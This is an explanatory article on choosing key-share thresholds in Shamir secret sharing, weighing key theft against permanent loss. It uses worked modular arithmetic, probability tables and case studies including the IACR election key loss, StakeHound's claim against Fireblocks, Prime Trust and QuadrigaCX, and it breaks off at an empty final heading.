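# Choosing key-share thresholds: theft resistance against permanent key loss

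## What does a key-share threshold do?

A key-share threshold is the number of pieces of a split secret key that people must bring together before the key works. Encryption turns a file into unreadable data, and only someone with the right key, a string of random bits, can turn it back. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) points out that a key kept in one well-guarded place can be lost through a single computer breakdown, sudden death or act of sabotage. Storing copies in several places guards against this, but gives a burglar or disloyal employee more chances to steal the key.

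Shamir's scheme divides the key into n pieces, called shares, so that any t of them can restore the key but fewer than t reveal nothing about it. The number t is the threshold, and the rule is called "t-of-n". The person, device or institution that keeps a share is a shareholder. Under a 3-of-5 rule, for example, five shareholders keep one share each, and any three of them can restore the key.

A higher threshold t makes it harder for thieves or colluding shareholders to gather enough shares, but it also makes ordinary accidents more likely to leave the owner with too few. The owner then loses the key and everything it encrypts. A company that archives a checkpoint (a saved copy of an AI model's weights) faces the same tradeoff as a bank or a registry when it picks t.

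### Two layers of keys

Owners rarely split the file itself, because in Shamir's scheme each share is as large as the secret (Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev, 2019, *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*). Five shares of a one-terabyte file would take up five terabytes. Other schemes have smaller shares but a weaker guarantee. Owners usually encrypt the file under one key and then encrypt that key under another, which cloud companies call envelope encryption.

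Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* describes how to protect a file with two keys. A computer near the file generates a new data key and encrypts the file with it. A second key, the wrapping key, then encrypts the data key. The owner stores the encrypted data key next to the encrypted file, which is safe because nobody can read the data key without the wrapping key. To read the file, the owner decrypts the data key with the wrapping key, then decrypts the file with the data key. Google's key service accepts at most 64 KiB per request, so it could not encrypt a large file directly.

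The owner can encrypt the wrapping key under a third key, and that one under a fourth, but AWS, Amazon's cloud business, notes that one key must stay in plaintext to decrypt the others. That top key is the one worth splitting. AWS keeps its own top keys inside certified hardware modules that never release them unencrypted. Splitting also protects the top key, but does not depend on one vendor's hardware.

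The arrangement saves work when an owner replaces the wrapping key, since only the data keys have to be re-encrypted, not the files. It also concentrates the risk, because one wrapping key can cover many data keys. An owner who loses that key, which is only a few dozen bytes long, may lose access to an entire archive.

Vault, a program in which companies store passwords and other secrets, encrypts its data with one key, encrypts that key with a root key, and encrypts the root key with an "unseal key", according to *Seal/Unseal*, by Vault's maker, HashiCorp. Vault splits the unseal key by Shamir's method. The default is 3-of-5, according to *HashiCorp Vault* (2026), a set of notes from a personal test installation. The root key of DNSSEC, the system of signatures that protects the internet's address records, has a higher threshold. Any five of seven key-holders can recover it, a provision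 for disasters on the scale of losing both American coasts, according to the opening example in the textbook chapter *Secret Sharing*.

### Splitting a key with small numbers

Suppose the key is the number 11, and the owner wants a 2-of-3 rule. All arithmetic is modulo 17, which means that only the remainder after division by 17 counts, so 21 becomes 4. The owner draws a random number between 0 and 16, gets 5, and writes down the line

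f(x) = 11 + 5x (mod 17).

The shares are the heights of this line at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 16, 4 and 9. The last two are remainders after dividing by 17: 5 × 2 + 11 = 21 leaves 4, and 5 × 3 + 11 = 26 leaves 9. The key is the height at x = 0, and the owner doesn't give that point to anyone.

Two points determine a line. Shareholders 1 and 2 see the height change from 16 to 4 in one step, a change of −12, which is 5 modulo 17. Going back one step from 16 gives 16 − 5 = 11. Shareholders 1 and 3 see a change of −7, or 10 modulo 17, over two steps, which is also 5 per step and gives 11 again. Shareholders 2 and 3 also get 11.

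Shareholder 1 alone knows that the line passes through 16 at x = 1. If the key were 0, the slope would have to be 16; if the key were 1, the slope would have to be 15; and so on down to a key of 16 with a slope of 0. Every possible key fits exactly one slope. The owner drew the slope at random, with all seventeen values equally likely, so all seventeen keys remain equally likely too. The share has not narrowed the search at all, and no amount of computing power changes that. (The draw has to include 0. If the owner threw out flat lines, shareholder 1 could cross 16 off the list.)

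For a threshold of t, the owner draws t−1 random coefficients to make a polynomial of degree t−1. It takes t points to determine this polynomial, so a 3-of-5 rule uses five points on a parabola. The prime used in place of 17 must be larger than both the secret and n. For a long key, Shamir suggests cutting it into blocks and sharing each block separately.

People can get a similar effect with padlocks, but it takes many locks and keys. Shamir begins with a puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when six or more of them are present. The smallest solution needs 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys.

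### Two tolerances, and the number that blocks

With a threshold of t out of n shares, an adversary can obtain up to t−1 shares without being able to steal the key, and the owner can lose up to n−t shares without losing the key. These two tolerances always add up to n−1, so raising t by one protects against one more stolen share but one fewer lost share. With five shares, for example, the tolerances total four whatever t is.

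In a t-of-n scheme, a thief needs t shares. Someone who only wants to lock the owner out must make n−t+1 shares unavailable, which leaves t−1, one too few to use the key. The shares can be destroyed, or their holders can refuse to use them.

| Rule | Compromised shares tolerated (t−1) | Vanished shares tolerated (n−t) | Shares a thief needs (t) | Shares needed to block access (n−t+1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
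| 1-of-5 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 2-of-5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 3-of-5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4-of-5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 5-of-5 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 5-of-7 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

A 1-of-5 threshold is equivalent to keeping five copies of the key. The owner can lose four and still have the key, but a thief needs to steal only one of the five. With a 5-of-5 threshold, a thief must steal every share, but the owner can't recover the key if one share is lost or one shareholder refuses to cooperate.

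The middle row is the case Shamir recommended, with n = 2t−1. It tolerates loss and theft at the same time. If a fire destroys two of the five shares and burglars copy two of the remaining three, the owner can still restore the key and the burglars cannot.

When t is greater than (n + 1)/2, it takes fewer people to block a recovery than to steal the key. Under a 5-of-7 rule, a thief needs five shares, but three absent or unwilling key-holders can stop a recovery. Shamir saw that this veto could paralyse a group of people who distrust each other, and he treated the balance between majority and minority as something to set deliberately by choosing t and n. An owner who raises t only to prevent theft also lets smaller groups block recovery.

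Instead of refusing to take part, a hostile shareholder can hand in a false share. In the example above, suppose shareholder 2 reports 5 instead of 4. Combined with shareholder 1's 16, this gives a slope of 6 and a key of 10, and nothing in the arithmetic reveals the error. If all three shareholders take part, the three pairs produce 10, 11 and 14, which proves that a share is wrong but not which one. Two-layer encryption can help the owner find the right key. AWS describes its wrapping cipher as having a built-in authentication tag, so a wrong key fails to open the data key and the owner can try the pairs until one works. This check limits the harm from a false share to about that of a missing one, whereas otherwise a single false share can spoil a recovery that had enough honest shareholders. Brandão and colleagues also point to verifiable secret sharing, a family of schemes that expose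 the misuse of a share.

### Separate thresholds for secrecy and availability

In a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Brandão and colleagues stress that "the threshold" is several numbers. They use f for the most components an adversary can compromise without breaking a given property, and k for the fewest sound components the system needs. In a k-of-n signature scheme, f is k−1 for the confidentiality of the key. For availability, f depends on the design but "ideally can be as high as" n−k. They call the threshold of an n-of-n split optimal for confidentiality and "pessimal" for availability. They say their examples are meant partly to prevent the misconception that a higher threshold simply means higher security.

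A security property that tolerates fewer compromises than another is not necessarily easier to break, because the attacks differ. Under a 3-of-5 threshold, a thief must copy three shares and a saboteur must destroy three, but the owner may never notice the copying. More shares also give an attacker more targets. The table lists the same tolerance for compromise for 5-of-5 and 5-of-7, although a thief facing 5-of-7 can choose the easiest five of the seven shares. Calculating the chance of theft or permanent loss requires an estimate of how likely each share is to leak or go missing.

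*NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) now requires cryptographers who submit schemes to state which thresholds apply to which security properties. Submitters should also describe what breaks once an adversary exceeds those thresholds. Each submission must define at least one "threshold profile", and NIST suggests in its notes that this give the number of parties, the corruption thresholds and the participation thresholds.

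The call always treats key secrecy as critical, but it lets submitters sacrifice availability where they do not deem it critical. It also accepts "security with abort", in which a malicious participant can halt a run of the protocol. That is sensible for a signing service, which can exclude the participant and try again. But for an archive that its owner must be able to open years later, availability matters as much as secrecy, so compliance with the call does not show that a scheme is good enough.

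### Restoring, computing together, signing together

A t-of-n rule can govern a key in three different ways.

The simplest way to use a key that has been split into shares is to rebuild it in one place, use it there and then destroy it. Shamir's example was a cheque-signing machine that reads any three executives' magnetic cards, briefly rebuilds the company's signature key and then erases it.

Threshold cryptography, in the narrower sense, lets shareholders compute with their shares without ever joining them. In an RSA signature example from Brandão and colleagues, a dealer splits the signing key into three numbers that add up to it. Each shareholder signs the message with one of the numbers, and the product of the three results is an ordinary valid signature. NIST includes AES, a cipher commonly used to encrypt files and data keys, among the algorithms that shareholders can run this way.

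In a multi-signature arrangement, each participant has their own whole key rather than a share of a common one, and a rule determines how many participants, or which ones, must sign for an action to be valid.

All three require the owner to choose t. When shareholders only pool their shares, the number needed to restore the key is always one more than the largest number that reveals nothing. Some joint computations need more participants. Brandão and colleagues mention protocols in which k = 2f+1, so with five parties and f = 2, all five must take part and one absent machine stops the work. Multi-signatures can't decrypt stored files, so some device must still keep the wrapping key and release it when enough signatures arrive. The key can leak or be lost from that one device.

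### What a threshold cannot protect

A threshold protects the key only while it is split into shares. Once enough shareholders have entered their shares into a Vault server, the server keeps the root key in memory and stays open until someone reseals it, the server restarts or its storage fails beyond repair. Resealing takes only one operator with root privileges. HashiCorp's *Security Model* does not promise protection against an attacker who can inspect the memory of a running Vault, and a 5-of-5 rule is no safer than 2-of-5 against such an attacker. Many installations start without shareholders, using an automatic mode in which an outside device or key service decrypts the root key. HashiCorp recommends this mode for most users.

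Reading the file also exposes the data key, even if the shareholders never join the wrapping key, because the machine that decrypts the file needs the data key in plain form. AWS's *Generate data keys* advises users to remove it from memory as soon as possible. A thief who copies it before then doesn't need any shares, and the stolen key will still open the old encrypted file after the owner replaces the wrapping key and issues new shares. To shut the thief out, the owner would have to encrypt the file again with a new data key, and even that would protect only copies made afterwards.

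A threshold also doesn't prevent the loss of the encrypted file. HashiCorp's security model gives the example of an attacker who controls the storage and deletes everything in it without a key.

A key-share threshold cannot protect a decrypted file, since anyone who has copied it can read it without a key. Similarly, Brandão and colleagues treat the leak of a decryption key as an all-or-nothing failure because nothing can restore the secrecy of messages whose encrypted form is already public.

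## How have keys been lost for good?

An owner who loses a key can sometimes replace what it protected. In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), which runs the main academic conferences on cryptography, could not decrypt the result of its election, so it held a second one. Two companies that reported in 2021 and later that they could not reach their ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, had no way to replace it. The best-known case of a lost key, at the Canadian exchange QuadrigaCX, turned out to be mainly fraud.

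### The IACR election: one key missing out of three

The IACR votes through Helios, a web program that encrypts each ballot and adds up the votes without decrypting them. Trustees then decrypt only the totals. The 2025 election was to fill seven posts, according to heise online's *WTF*. The three members of the election committee were the trustees, and all three were needed to decrypt (3-of-3), so that no two could learn the result or read anyone's vote without the third.

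After a month of voting, one trustee could not supply his key, so nobody could read the totals, although the encrypted ballots were intact. The IACR announced that he had "irretrievably lost" the key, in a notice that Gutmann (2025) forwarded to a cryptography mailing list in *When your security is too secure*. heise online identified the trustee as Moti Yung, a researcher at Google. The hosts of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever, in *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard* (2025), understood that the key was on a USB stick but weren't sure whether he had lost the stick or only the file.

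In Helios, each trustee draws a secret number and publishes a matching public key. The product of these public keys encrypts the ballots. The key that decrypts them is the sum of the secret numbers, which nobody ever computes. The method is simple enough for a knowledgeable trustee to check the code on the spot. But losing any one of the numbers stops the count, so Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira called the method "even more fragile than the single-key protocol" in *REACTIVE*, a study of election trustees they wrote before the failure.

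The association started a new election at once. It also announced that any two of the three keys would be enough in future and that trustees would get clearer written procedures, the journalist Turner reported. Yung resigned as a trustee, and Michel Abdalla replaced him.

The podcast's hosts said that Helios does not yet support a rule such as 2-of-3, but trustees can get the same effect by copying keys. Benaloh and colleagues describe three trustees sitting around a table, each of whom gives a copy of their key to the person on the left. Each trustee then holds two of the three keys, so no one can decrypt alone, but any two trustees together have all three keys.

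Schneier (2025) reported the change in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, a post on his security blog. A commenter asked whether any two trustees could now collude, which the association had wanted to prevent. Another commenter, Clive Robinson, agreed that they could and proposed five trustees with a threshold of three. Shamir recommended this balance, and two colluding trustees would again fall short of the threshold, but the association would have to find two additional careful trustees.

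Two colluding trustees could do only limited harm. In a verifiable voting system, outsiders can in principle check the count without any key, as Benaloh and colleagues point out, so the trustees protect the secrecy of the votes rather than the correctness of the result. The association could repeat the vote, but it could not make members' choices secret again once someone had read them. If collusion and key loss had been equally likely, the 3-of-3 rule would have been defensible. But three respected colleagues are probably more likely to lose a file than to conspire, and whether 2-of-3 is the better rule depends on how much more likely.

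Benaloh and colleagues argue that requiring every key also gives the organiser and the technology supplier a strong incentive to obtain copies of all the keys in advance, because people will mostly blame them when a volunteer loses one. An organiser with a full set of copies can read every vote, whatever the official threshold is.

### StakeHound and Fireblocks: two of four shares

StakeHound, a Swiss company, pooled investors' ether for staking, which means locking up coins to help run the Ethereum network in return for payment. Getting the coins back requires a withdrawal key. In June 2021 StakeHound filed a suit in a Tel Aviv court against Fireblocks, an Israeli company that sells systems for storing and moving cryptocurrency. According to its lawyers' notice, Gornitzky's *Our firm filed a US$75 million claim* (2021), StakeHound accused Fireblocks of losing access to keys under Fireblocks's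 control. The claim concerned 38,178 ether.

According to StakeHound, the withdrawal key had a 3-of-4 threshold, and Fireblocks was responsible for two of the four shares. In *StakeHound Sues Fireblocks Over ETH 38K Staking Wound*, Aguilar quotes StakeHound's allegations that Fireblocks generated its private keys outside its production environment, left the keys that decrypt its two shares out of the backup, and then lost those keys.

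If this is right, the two shares may still exist in encrypted form, but an encrypted share can't be used without its decryption key. Encrypting the shares helped protect them from thieves, but it also meant that losing a decryption key could make a share unusable.

Fireblocks sent its backups to another firm, Coincover. According to ForkLog's *Lawsuit filed against Fireblocks over alleged loss of 38,178 ETH*, the complaint alleges that Coincover received incorrect data and that a confidentiality agreement prevented its staff from checking the data at the start. If so, Coincover had no way of knowing whether the backups would work.

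Fireblocks denied wrongdoing and said that the lost keys were outside its platform (CoinDesk, 2021). According to CoolWallet, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys, Fireblocks also argued in a blog post that storing the keys was never its job. CTech's *Loss of $75 million in Ether highlights infancy of crypto infrastructure* quotes an industry commentator named Zehavi, who found it unclear who was responsible for storing the shares or backing them up. The two companies mainly disputed who was responsible for the keys, and these reports describe a claim and a denial, not a court's finding.

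The allegation is at least consistent with the 3-of-4 rule. Fireblocks could not have taken StakeHound's ether with two shares, but losing both by mistake would have left too few for anyone to recover it. If someone else had held a fifth share, three usable shares would have remained, enough to recover the ether.

StakeHound learned of the problem on 2 May 2021, according to CoolWallet, and went to court after attempts to restore access had failed.

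### Prime Trust: the missing steel plates

Prime Trust, an American company that held cryptocurrency for other businesses, described its loss in a bankruptcy filing quoted in 404 Media's *'The Wallet Event'*. In March 2018 the company created a wallet that it later called the "98f Wallet". Signers needed hand-held devices to approve a payment, and Unlock Blockchain reports that the wallet also required several signatures. As a backup, the company engraved the wallet's recovery phrases, the words from which an owner can rebuild its keys, on steel plates, but it then lost the plates.

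According to Unlock Blockchain, the company moved its wallets to a system run by Fireblocks in 2019, but didn't realise that the move was incomplete and kept giving clients the old wallet's address. Nevada's regulators instead alleged, in a court petition described by Fortune (2023), that new managers had brought the old wallets back into use in January 2021. Either way, paying ether into a wallet requires no key, so deposits kept arriving. In December 2021 a customer asked for a large withdrawal, and the company discovered that it could not open the wallet.

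Over the following months Prime Trust spent $76.4 million on ether to meet customers' withdrawals. The coins in the inaccessible wallet were worth $38.9 million on 22 August 2023. 404 Media reports that the company did not tell its customers or regulators about the lost access for months. In June 2023 Nevada, which considered the company insolvent, asked a court to let it take control, and bankruptcy followed. Cubellis, an executive of a bitcoin company, writes in *What Was the Prime Trust Bankruptcy?* that in July 2025 a court awarded the mixed-up client assets to the bankruptcy estate rather than to the customers.

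Besides the wallet, the filing lists poor oversight of spending and trouble with regulators as causes of the company's problems. Prime Trust told the court that the loss was "aberrant" and very unlikely to happen again, but the company had failed to notice for an unknown period that its backup had disappeared.

Someone may have destroyed the missing plates or thrown them away, but a thief may also have kept them. In this case the public ledger offered some reassurance, because it showed the coins still in the wallet in August 2023. The owner of an encrypted file gets no such signal when a key share goes missing, because a thief can copy and decrypt the file without changing the original. The owner has to count that share as both unavailable and possibly compromised.

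### QuadrigaCX: fraud behind a story of lost passwords

In January 2019 QuadrigaCX, once Canada's largest cryptocurrency exchange, announced that its founder and chief executive, Gerald Cotten, had died in India the month before. By 5 February it had closed its platform and filed for protection from its creditors. It owed C$215 million to more than 76,000 clients. According to CTV News, most people thought the money was still in encrypted wallets whose password only Cotten had known.

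In *QuadrigaCX* (2020), the Ontario Securities Commission's enforcement staff concluded that Cotten's death had not caused most of the losses. They had spent ten months reviewing trading records, blockchain data and witness interviews. The platform had almost no assets left when he died, and the staff thought it would most likely have collapsed even if he had lived.

Quadriga assured its clients that it kept most of their bitcoin in "cold storage", meaning that the keys stay offline, and in 2018 Cotten claimed in an email that the wallets required several signatures. The staff found both claims untrue. From 2016 Cotten alone controlled the clients' coins, which was in practice a 1-of-1 rule. He once told a contractor that an address was a cold-storage wallet when it was his own account at another exchange.

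He also credited accounts under false names with money that did not exist, and used it to buy real coins from clients. When the price of those coins fell, selling them did not raise enough to pay those clients, so he took the difference from other clients' deposits. Ontario Securities Commission staff broke down the shortfall as follows.

| Where the money went | C$ million |
|---|---|
| Cotten's trading on Quadriga under false names | 115 |
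| Cotten's trading on three other exchanges | 28 |
| Cotten's living and travel expenses | 2 |
| Estimated operating loss | 1 |
| Not identified | 23 |
| Total shortfall | 169 |

The bankruptcy trustee, Ernst & Young, recovered or identified the other C$46 million. A bank had frozen more than half of that money in January 2018.

The first three rows add up to C$145 million, or 86% of the shortfall. The staff could not identify the other C$23 million, but suspected that much of it was further trading losses, fees and personal spending. They did not examine Cotten's encrypted devices, and they cautioned that no tribunal or court had tested their findings. Some coins may therefore still be locked behind a password that was lost when he died. If the staff's other figures are right, those coins make up at most 14% of the shortfall.

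Quadriga did lose some coins for good, but because of a coding error that trapped more than 67,000 ether in June 2017. The ether was worth about C$10 million when the staff wrote. Extra key-holders would not have helped, because the fault was in the program that held the coins.

As the only key-holder, Cotten could take the clients' coins without anyone's consent, and nobody else could have moved them after his death if any had been left. The case is a poor example of a fortune locked away by a lost key, although people often tell it as one. Quadriga's clients did not know which addresses belonged to it, so outsiders couldn't tell a locked wallet from an empty one.

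The staff published their review instead of bringing a case because nobody was left to punish. Canadian regulators had issued guidance in January 2020 on when securities law applies to exchanges that hold their clients' coins.

### How much bitcoin have people lost?

The biggest figures for lost keys concern bitcoin. In 2026 Changpeng Zhao, the founder of the exchange Binance, guessed that 10–20% of existing bitcoins are lost or stuck, according to Webull. That is roughly 2 to 4 million of the 20.07 million coins mined so far. Webull also cites an estimate of 2.3 to 4 million by the custody company BitGo. This includes about 1.1 million coins belonging to Satoshi Nakamoto, bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, who has never moved them but may still be able to. Without those coins, BitGo's range is 1.2 to 2.9 million. Pluang's *Millions of Bitcoin are estimated lost, reinforcing scarcity and value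 for holders* (2026) cites researchers' estimate of about 3.1 million, or 15.5% of all mined coins.

Analysts cannot observe lost keys directly, so they use bitcoin's public transaction record, which shows when the coins at each address last moved, and suspect that coins that have not moved for many years are lost. The estimate depends on the cut-off they choose. Ledger, another maker of key-storage devices, describes a usual cut-off of five to ten years or more, and the figure of 3.1 million is based on coins that have not moved for over seven. Only a small number of coins are provably lost, for instance because someone sent them to an address that nobody can spend from.

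Many owners of dormant coins still have their keys. In April 2024, someone moved $50 million worth of bitcoin out of a wallet that had been inactive for almost 14 years. Roberts (2024) noted in Fortune that a wallet from bitcoin's early days becomes active again nearly every week. Analysts told Techopedia that long inactivity does not prove that coins have permanently left circulation.

Even a correct total of lost bitcoin would be a poor guide to how often a trained shareholder loses a share. The estimates count coins rather than keys, so one wealthy owner can outweigh thousands of small ones. They also leave out how many keys there were and how long people held them, which are both needed to calculate a yearly loss rate. Many early owners were individuals with a single key to coins worth less than a cent each, so they had little reason to look after it. A shareholder in an organisation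 has instructions, colleagues and a key known to be valuable. The bitcoin figures are therefore probably too high for trained shareholders, by an unknown amount.

The IACR's elections give a rough loss rate for comparison, because under a 3-of-3 rule the loss of a key with no backup always comes to light. The IACR used paper ballots until 2008, according to its bylaws as quoted by a reader under Schneier's post. If it then held one electronic election a year with three trustees each time, Yung's key was one lost out of about fifty, or 2% per key per election. Because this estimate rests on one loss, the true rate could be anything from well under 1% to about 10%. Earlier trustees may also have lost a key and used a copy without saying so.

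Experts evidently lose keys too. Ben Adida, who created Helios, told the *New York Times* that managing secret keys is the hardest part, "even among the world's best cryptographers".

### What caused the losses

Shares can go missing in several ways, and a lower threshold or more shares would help with only some of them.

| Cause | Where it occurred | Would spare shares have helped? |
|---|---|---|
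| Forgotten or discarded material | Yung's key; Prime Trust's plates | Yes, if the shares were in separate hands |
| Death or departure | Individual bitcoin owners; none of the four organisations, as far as anyone has established | Yes |
| Untested backup | StakeHound (alleged); Prime Trust | Only if the other shares were sound |
| Faulty setup | StakeHound (alleged); Prime Trust's incomplete move; Quadriga's coding error | Often not, because one mistake can affect every share |
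| Fraud mistaken for loss | QuadrigaCX | No |

None of the four organisations is confirmed to have lost its keys because a key-holder died, though this does happen to individuals. *How Many Bitcoin Are Lost?*, a guide by the wallet maker OneKey, lists owners who die without arranging for their heirs to inherit the key, alongside people who forget a password or destroy the device that holds their only copy. Losses caused by people leaving an organisation are harder to trace. Prime Trust changed its management between creating the wallet and discovering the loss, and people who knew where the plates were may have left, but nobody has shown that this caused the loss.

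When an untested backup fails, it is often the second failure. The first takes the key out of daily use, and the owner discovers the second only when trying to recover the key. At Prime Trust, years may have passed between these two events. Some of the shares an owner has listed may therefore no longer work. If two shares in a 3-of-5 scheme have failed unnoticed, recovery requires all three that remain.

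Fraud calls for the opposite remedy from accidental loss. Spare shares protect an owner when shareholders lose theirs, but Quadriga's clients needed a threshold of at least two, with shareholders Cotten did not control, so that he could not act alone. Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether a key was really lost. Under a 3-of-3 rule, a trustee who wants to stop a count can falsely claim to have lost the key. Nothing suggests that Yung did this, and he could not have seen the totals before the others decrypted them with him.

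All four cases became public because the key could not be recovered. An organisation that loses one share out of five and restores its key with three of the others has little reason to announce it. The known cases therefore show how keys are lost, but not how often shares are lost or how often a threshold has prevented the loss of a key.

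## How are the chances of theft and loss calculated?

An owner can compare thresholds by estimating, for each share, the chance that the owner will be unable to use it and the chance that an adversary will obtain it. If these events are independent across shares, the owner can then use elementary probability to calculate the risks of key loss and key theft for any t and n.

### Four states of a share

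In *On Cryptocurrency Wallet Design*, Eyal (2021) sorts a cryptocurrency wallet's keys into four states according to who can use them. He also counts portions of a single key as keys, so the same states apply to shares. The last column below gives an invented chance of each state over some fixed period.

| State | Can the owner use it? | Can an adversary use it? | Example | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
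| Safe | Yes | No | The shareholder still has the only copy | 94% |
| Lost | No | No | A fire, a discarded hard drive, a forgotten password | 4% |
| Leaked | Yes | Yes | A program that records keystrokes copies it | 1% |
| Stolen | No | Yes | A burglar takes the only written copy | 1% |

The unavailability rate u is the chance that a share is lost or stolen, here 4% + 1% = 5%. The compromise rate c is the chance that a share is leaked or stolen, here 1% + 1% = 2%. Stolen shares count towards both rates. The risks calculated below from these rates are illustrations, not estimates for any real organisation.

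The same categories cover disloyal shareholders. If a shareholder sells a copy of a share but still helps the owner, the share counts as leaked. If the shareholder also refuses to help, it counts as stolen.

### From one share to the whole key

Under a 3-of-5 rule, an attacker needs at least three shares. The chance of getting three particular shares and missing the other two is 0.02³ × 0.98², or about 0.00077%. There are ten ways to choose three of the five shares, so the chance of getting exactly three is about 0.0077%. Adding the much smaller chances of getting four or five gives a theft risk of about 0.0078%, or 1 in 13,000.

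The general formula for the chance that an adversary obtains exactly i of n shares is

C(n, i) × c^i × (1 − c)^(n−i),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i shares out of n. The risk of key theft is the sum of this expression for i = t, t+1 and so on up to n. The risk of key loss is the same kind of sum with u in place of c, starting at n−t+1 unavailable shares. Under 3-of-5 the sum again starts at three, and the result is about 0.12%, or 1 in 860.

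| Rule | Risk of key theft | Risk of key loss | Best if theft is this many times worse than loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 9.6% | 0.00003% | less than 0.0003 |
| 2-of-5 | 0.38% | 0.003% | 0.0003 to 0.3 |
| 3-of-5 | 0.0078% | 0.12% | 0.3 to 280 |
| 4-of-5 | 0.00008% | 2.3% | 280 to 260,000 |
| 5-of-5 | 0.0000003% | 23% | more than 260,000 |

Raising the threshold from three to four makes theft about a hundred times less likely, but makes key loss about twenty times more likely, raising its chance to 1 in 44.

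The two risks depend only on u and c. If the 5% consisted entirely of lost shares and the 2% entirely of leaked ones, the table would not change. The mix of faults does affect the chance that theft, loss or both will happen, which is what Eyal calculates. For a 2-of-3 wallet in which each key has a 10% chance of being stolen and no other fault, he reports a failure risk of 2.8%. The formulas give 2.8% for theft and 2.8% for loss. The combined risk is no higher because a thief who takes two keys also locks the owner out, so theft and loss always happen together.

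### When is a higher threshold worth it?

The last column of the table comes from comparing neighbouring thresholds. Moving from 3-of-5 to 4-of-5 changes the outcome in only two situations. If an adversary holds exactly three shares, the higher threshold prevents a theft. If exactly two shares are unavailable, it causes a key loss, because the remaining three are enough only under 3-of-5. The owner gains if the chance of the first situation, multiplied by how many times worse theft is than loss, exceeds the chance of the second.

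There are as many ways to choose t shares as to choose the n−t left over, so those counts cancel. The owner should raise the threshold from t to t+1 only if the cost ratio exceeds

u^(n−t) × (1−u)^t / [c^t × (1−c)^(n−t)].

Suppose each share independently has a 2% chance of being stolen and a 5% chance of being lost. Moving from 3-of-5 to 4-of-5 reduces the expected harm only if theft of the key is more than (0.05² × 0.95³) / (0.02³ × 0.98²), or about 280, times as bad as its loss. Moving from 2-of-5 to 3-of-5 reduces it if theft is more than about 0.3 times as bad, so 3-of-5 is best between these two values. For example, if losing the key counts as 1 unit of harm and theft as 100, the expected harm is 0.38 under 2-of-5, 0.009 under 3-of-5 and 0.023 under 4-of-5.

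Sah (1990), in *An Explicit Closed-Form Formula for Profit-Maximizing k-out-of-n Systems*, solved the same problem for systems such as relay circuits. A relay can fail to close when it should, or fail to open when it should, and the designer chooses how many closed relays will close the whole system. A relay that fails to close corresponds to an unavailable share, and one that fails to open corresponds to a compromised share. Translated into shares, Sah's formula gives the best threshold in one step. The owner calculates

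K = [ln(cost ratio) + n × ln((1−c)/u)] / ln[(1−u)(1−c)/(uc)]

and rounds up to the next whole number. With five shares, the rates above and a cost ratio of 1, K is 2.18 and the best threshold is 3. With a cost ratio of 1,000, K is 3.19 and the best threshold is 4.

The result holds only if the owner is more likely to have a given share than an adversary is (1−u greater than c). If the adversary is more likely to have it, Sah shows that the best threshold must be either n or zero, and a threshold of zero gives no protection.

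Each step up in the threshold requires the cost ratio to grow by a factor of (1−u)(1−c)/(uc), which is 931 in the example. This is why 3-of-5 suits such a wide range of ratios. An owner who knows only that theft is between equally bad and two hundred times worse than loss knows enough about costs to choose 3-of-5.

At t = 3 the rule contains c³, so raising c from 2% to 4% lowers the upper limit for 3-of-5 from 280 to 36. This affects that choice as much as making theft almost eight times worse. At c = 10% the limit is below 3. Within this model, an owner usually learns more from a better estimate of c or u than from working out exact costs.

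Sah's cost ratio also depends on how often the system is in each of its two modes. For a key, this means the owner should multiply the harm from loss by the chance of ever needing the key. Suppose theft would be 50 times worse than being unable to open a file when the owner needs it, and the chance of needing it is one in ten. The ratio is then 500, and 4-of-5 is better than 3-of-5.

If an owner thinks each share is as likely to be lost as stolen (u = c) and considers losing the key as bad as having it stolen, Sah's formula gives a simple majority as the best threshold for any odd n. This is the rule n = 2t−1, which Shamir proposed and *Mission Impossible* (2021), a paper on securing master keys, repeats.

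### Adding shareholders

Two additional shareholders can reduce both risks at once. All the rows below use u = 5% and c = 2%.

| Rule | Risk of key theft | Risk of key loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 0.12% | 0.73% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.0078% | 0.12% |
| 3-of-6 | 0.015% | 0.0086% |
| 4-of-6 | 0.00023% | 0.22% |
| 4-of-7 | 0.0005% | 0.019% |

Moving from 3-of-5 to 4-of-7 makes theft about fifteen times less likely and loss about six times less likely. A 4-of-7 scheme tolerates one more compromised share and one more unavailable share, which outweighs the added risk of having two more shares that could be compromised or become unavailable.

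Adding one shareholder cannot reduce both risks. If the threshold stays at three, a thief has one more share to target, and theft becomes twice as likely. If the threshold rises to four, the owner can still tolerate only two unavailable shares, now out of six, and loss becomes twice as likely. Brandão and colleagues note that increasing n at a fixed threshold typically improves availability when components fail only by crashing. The 3-of-6 row shows that this also weakens secrecy.

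The gain from 4-of-7 depends on the new shareholders being independent of the others and about as reliable. If one event can affect several shareholders at once, these figures are far too optimistic. The new shareholders can be less reliable than the original five and still reduce both risks. The 4-of-7 rule does worse on theft than 3-of-5 only when an adversary holds exactly two of the original five shares and both new ones. It does better when the adversary holds exactly three original shares and neither new one. With c = 2%, an adversary is 49 times likelier to hold exactly two original shares than exactly three. The new shareholders therefore reduce the theft risk as long as each one's odds of compromise are below 1 to 7 (7 is the square root of 49), which means a compromise rate below 12.5%. For loss, the same calculation gives a limit of about 18.7% on each new shareholder's unavailability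 rate.

Eyal found a similar result when he lowered the quality of keys as their number rose. With the chance of theft fixed at 1% per key, seven keys that each had a 3% chance of loss led to about a tenth as many wallet failures as three keys that each had a 1% chance of loss.

The best threshold rises as an owner adds shareholders. Sah shows that it rises by less than half a share for each new one when u is greater than c. In the example it rises by about 0.44 per shareholder, so with nine shareholders and a cost ratio of 1 the best rule is 4-of-9, slightly less than a majority. With a cost ratio of 100 it is 5-of-9.

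### A model with a different answer

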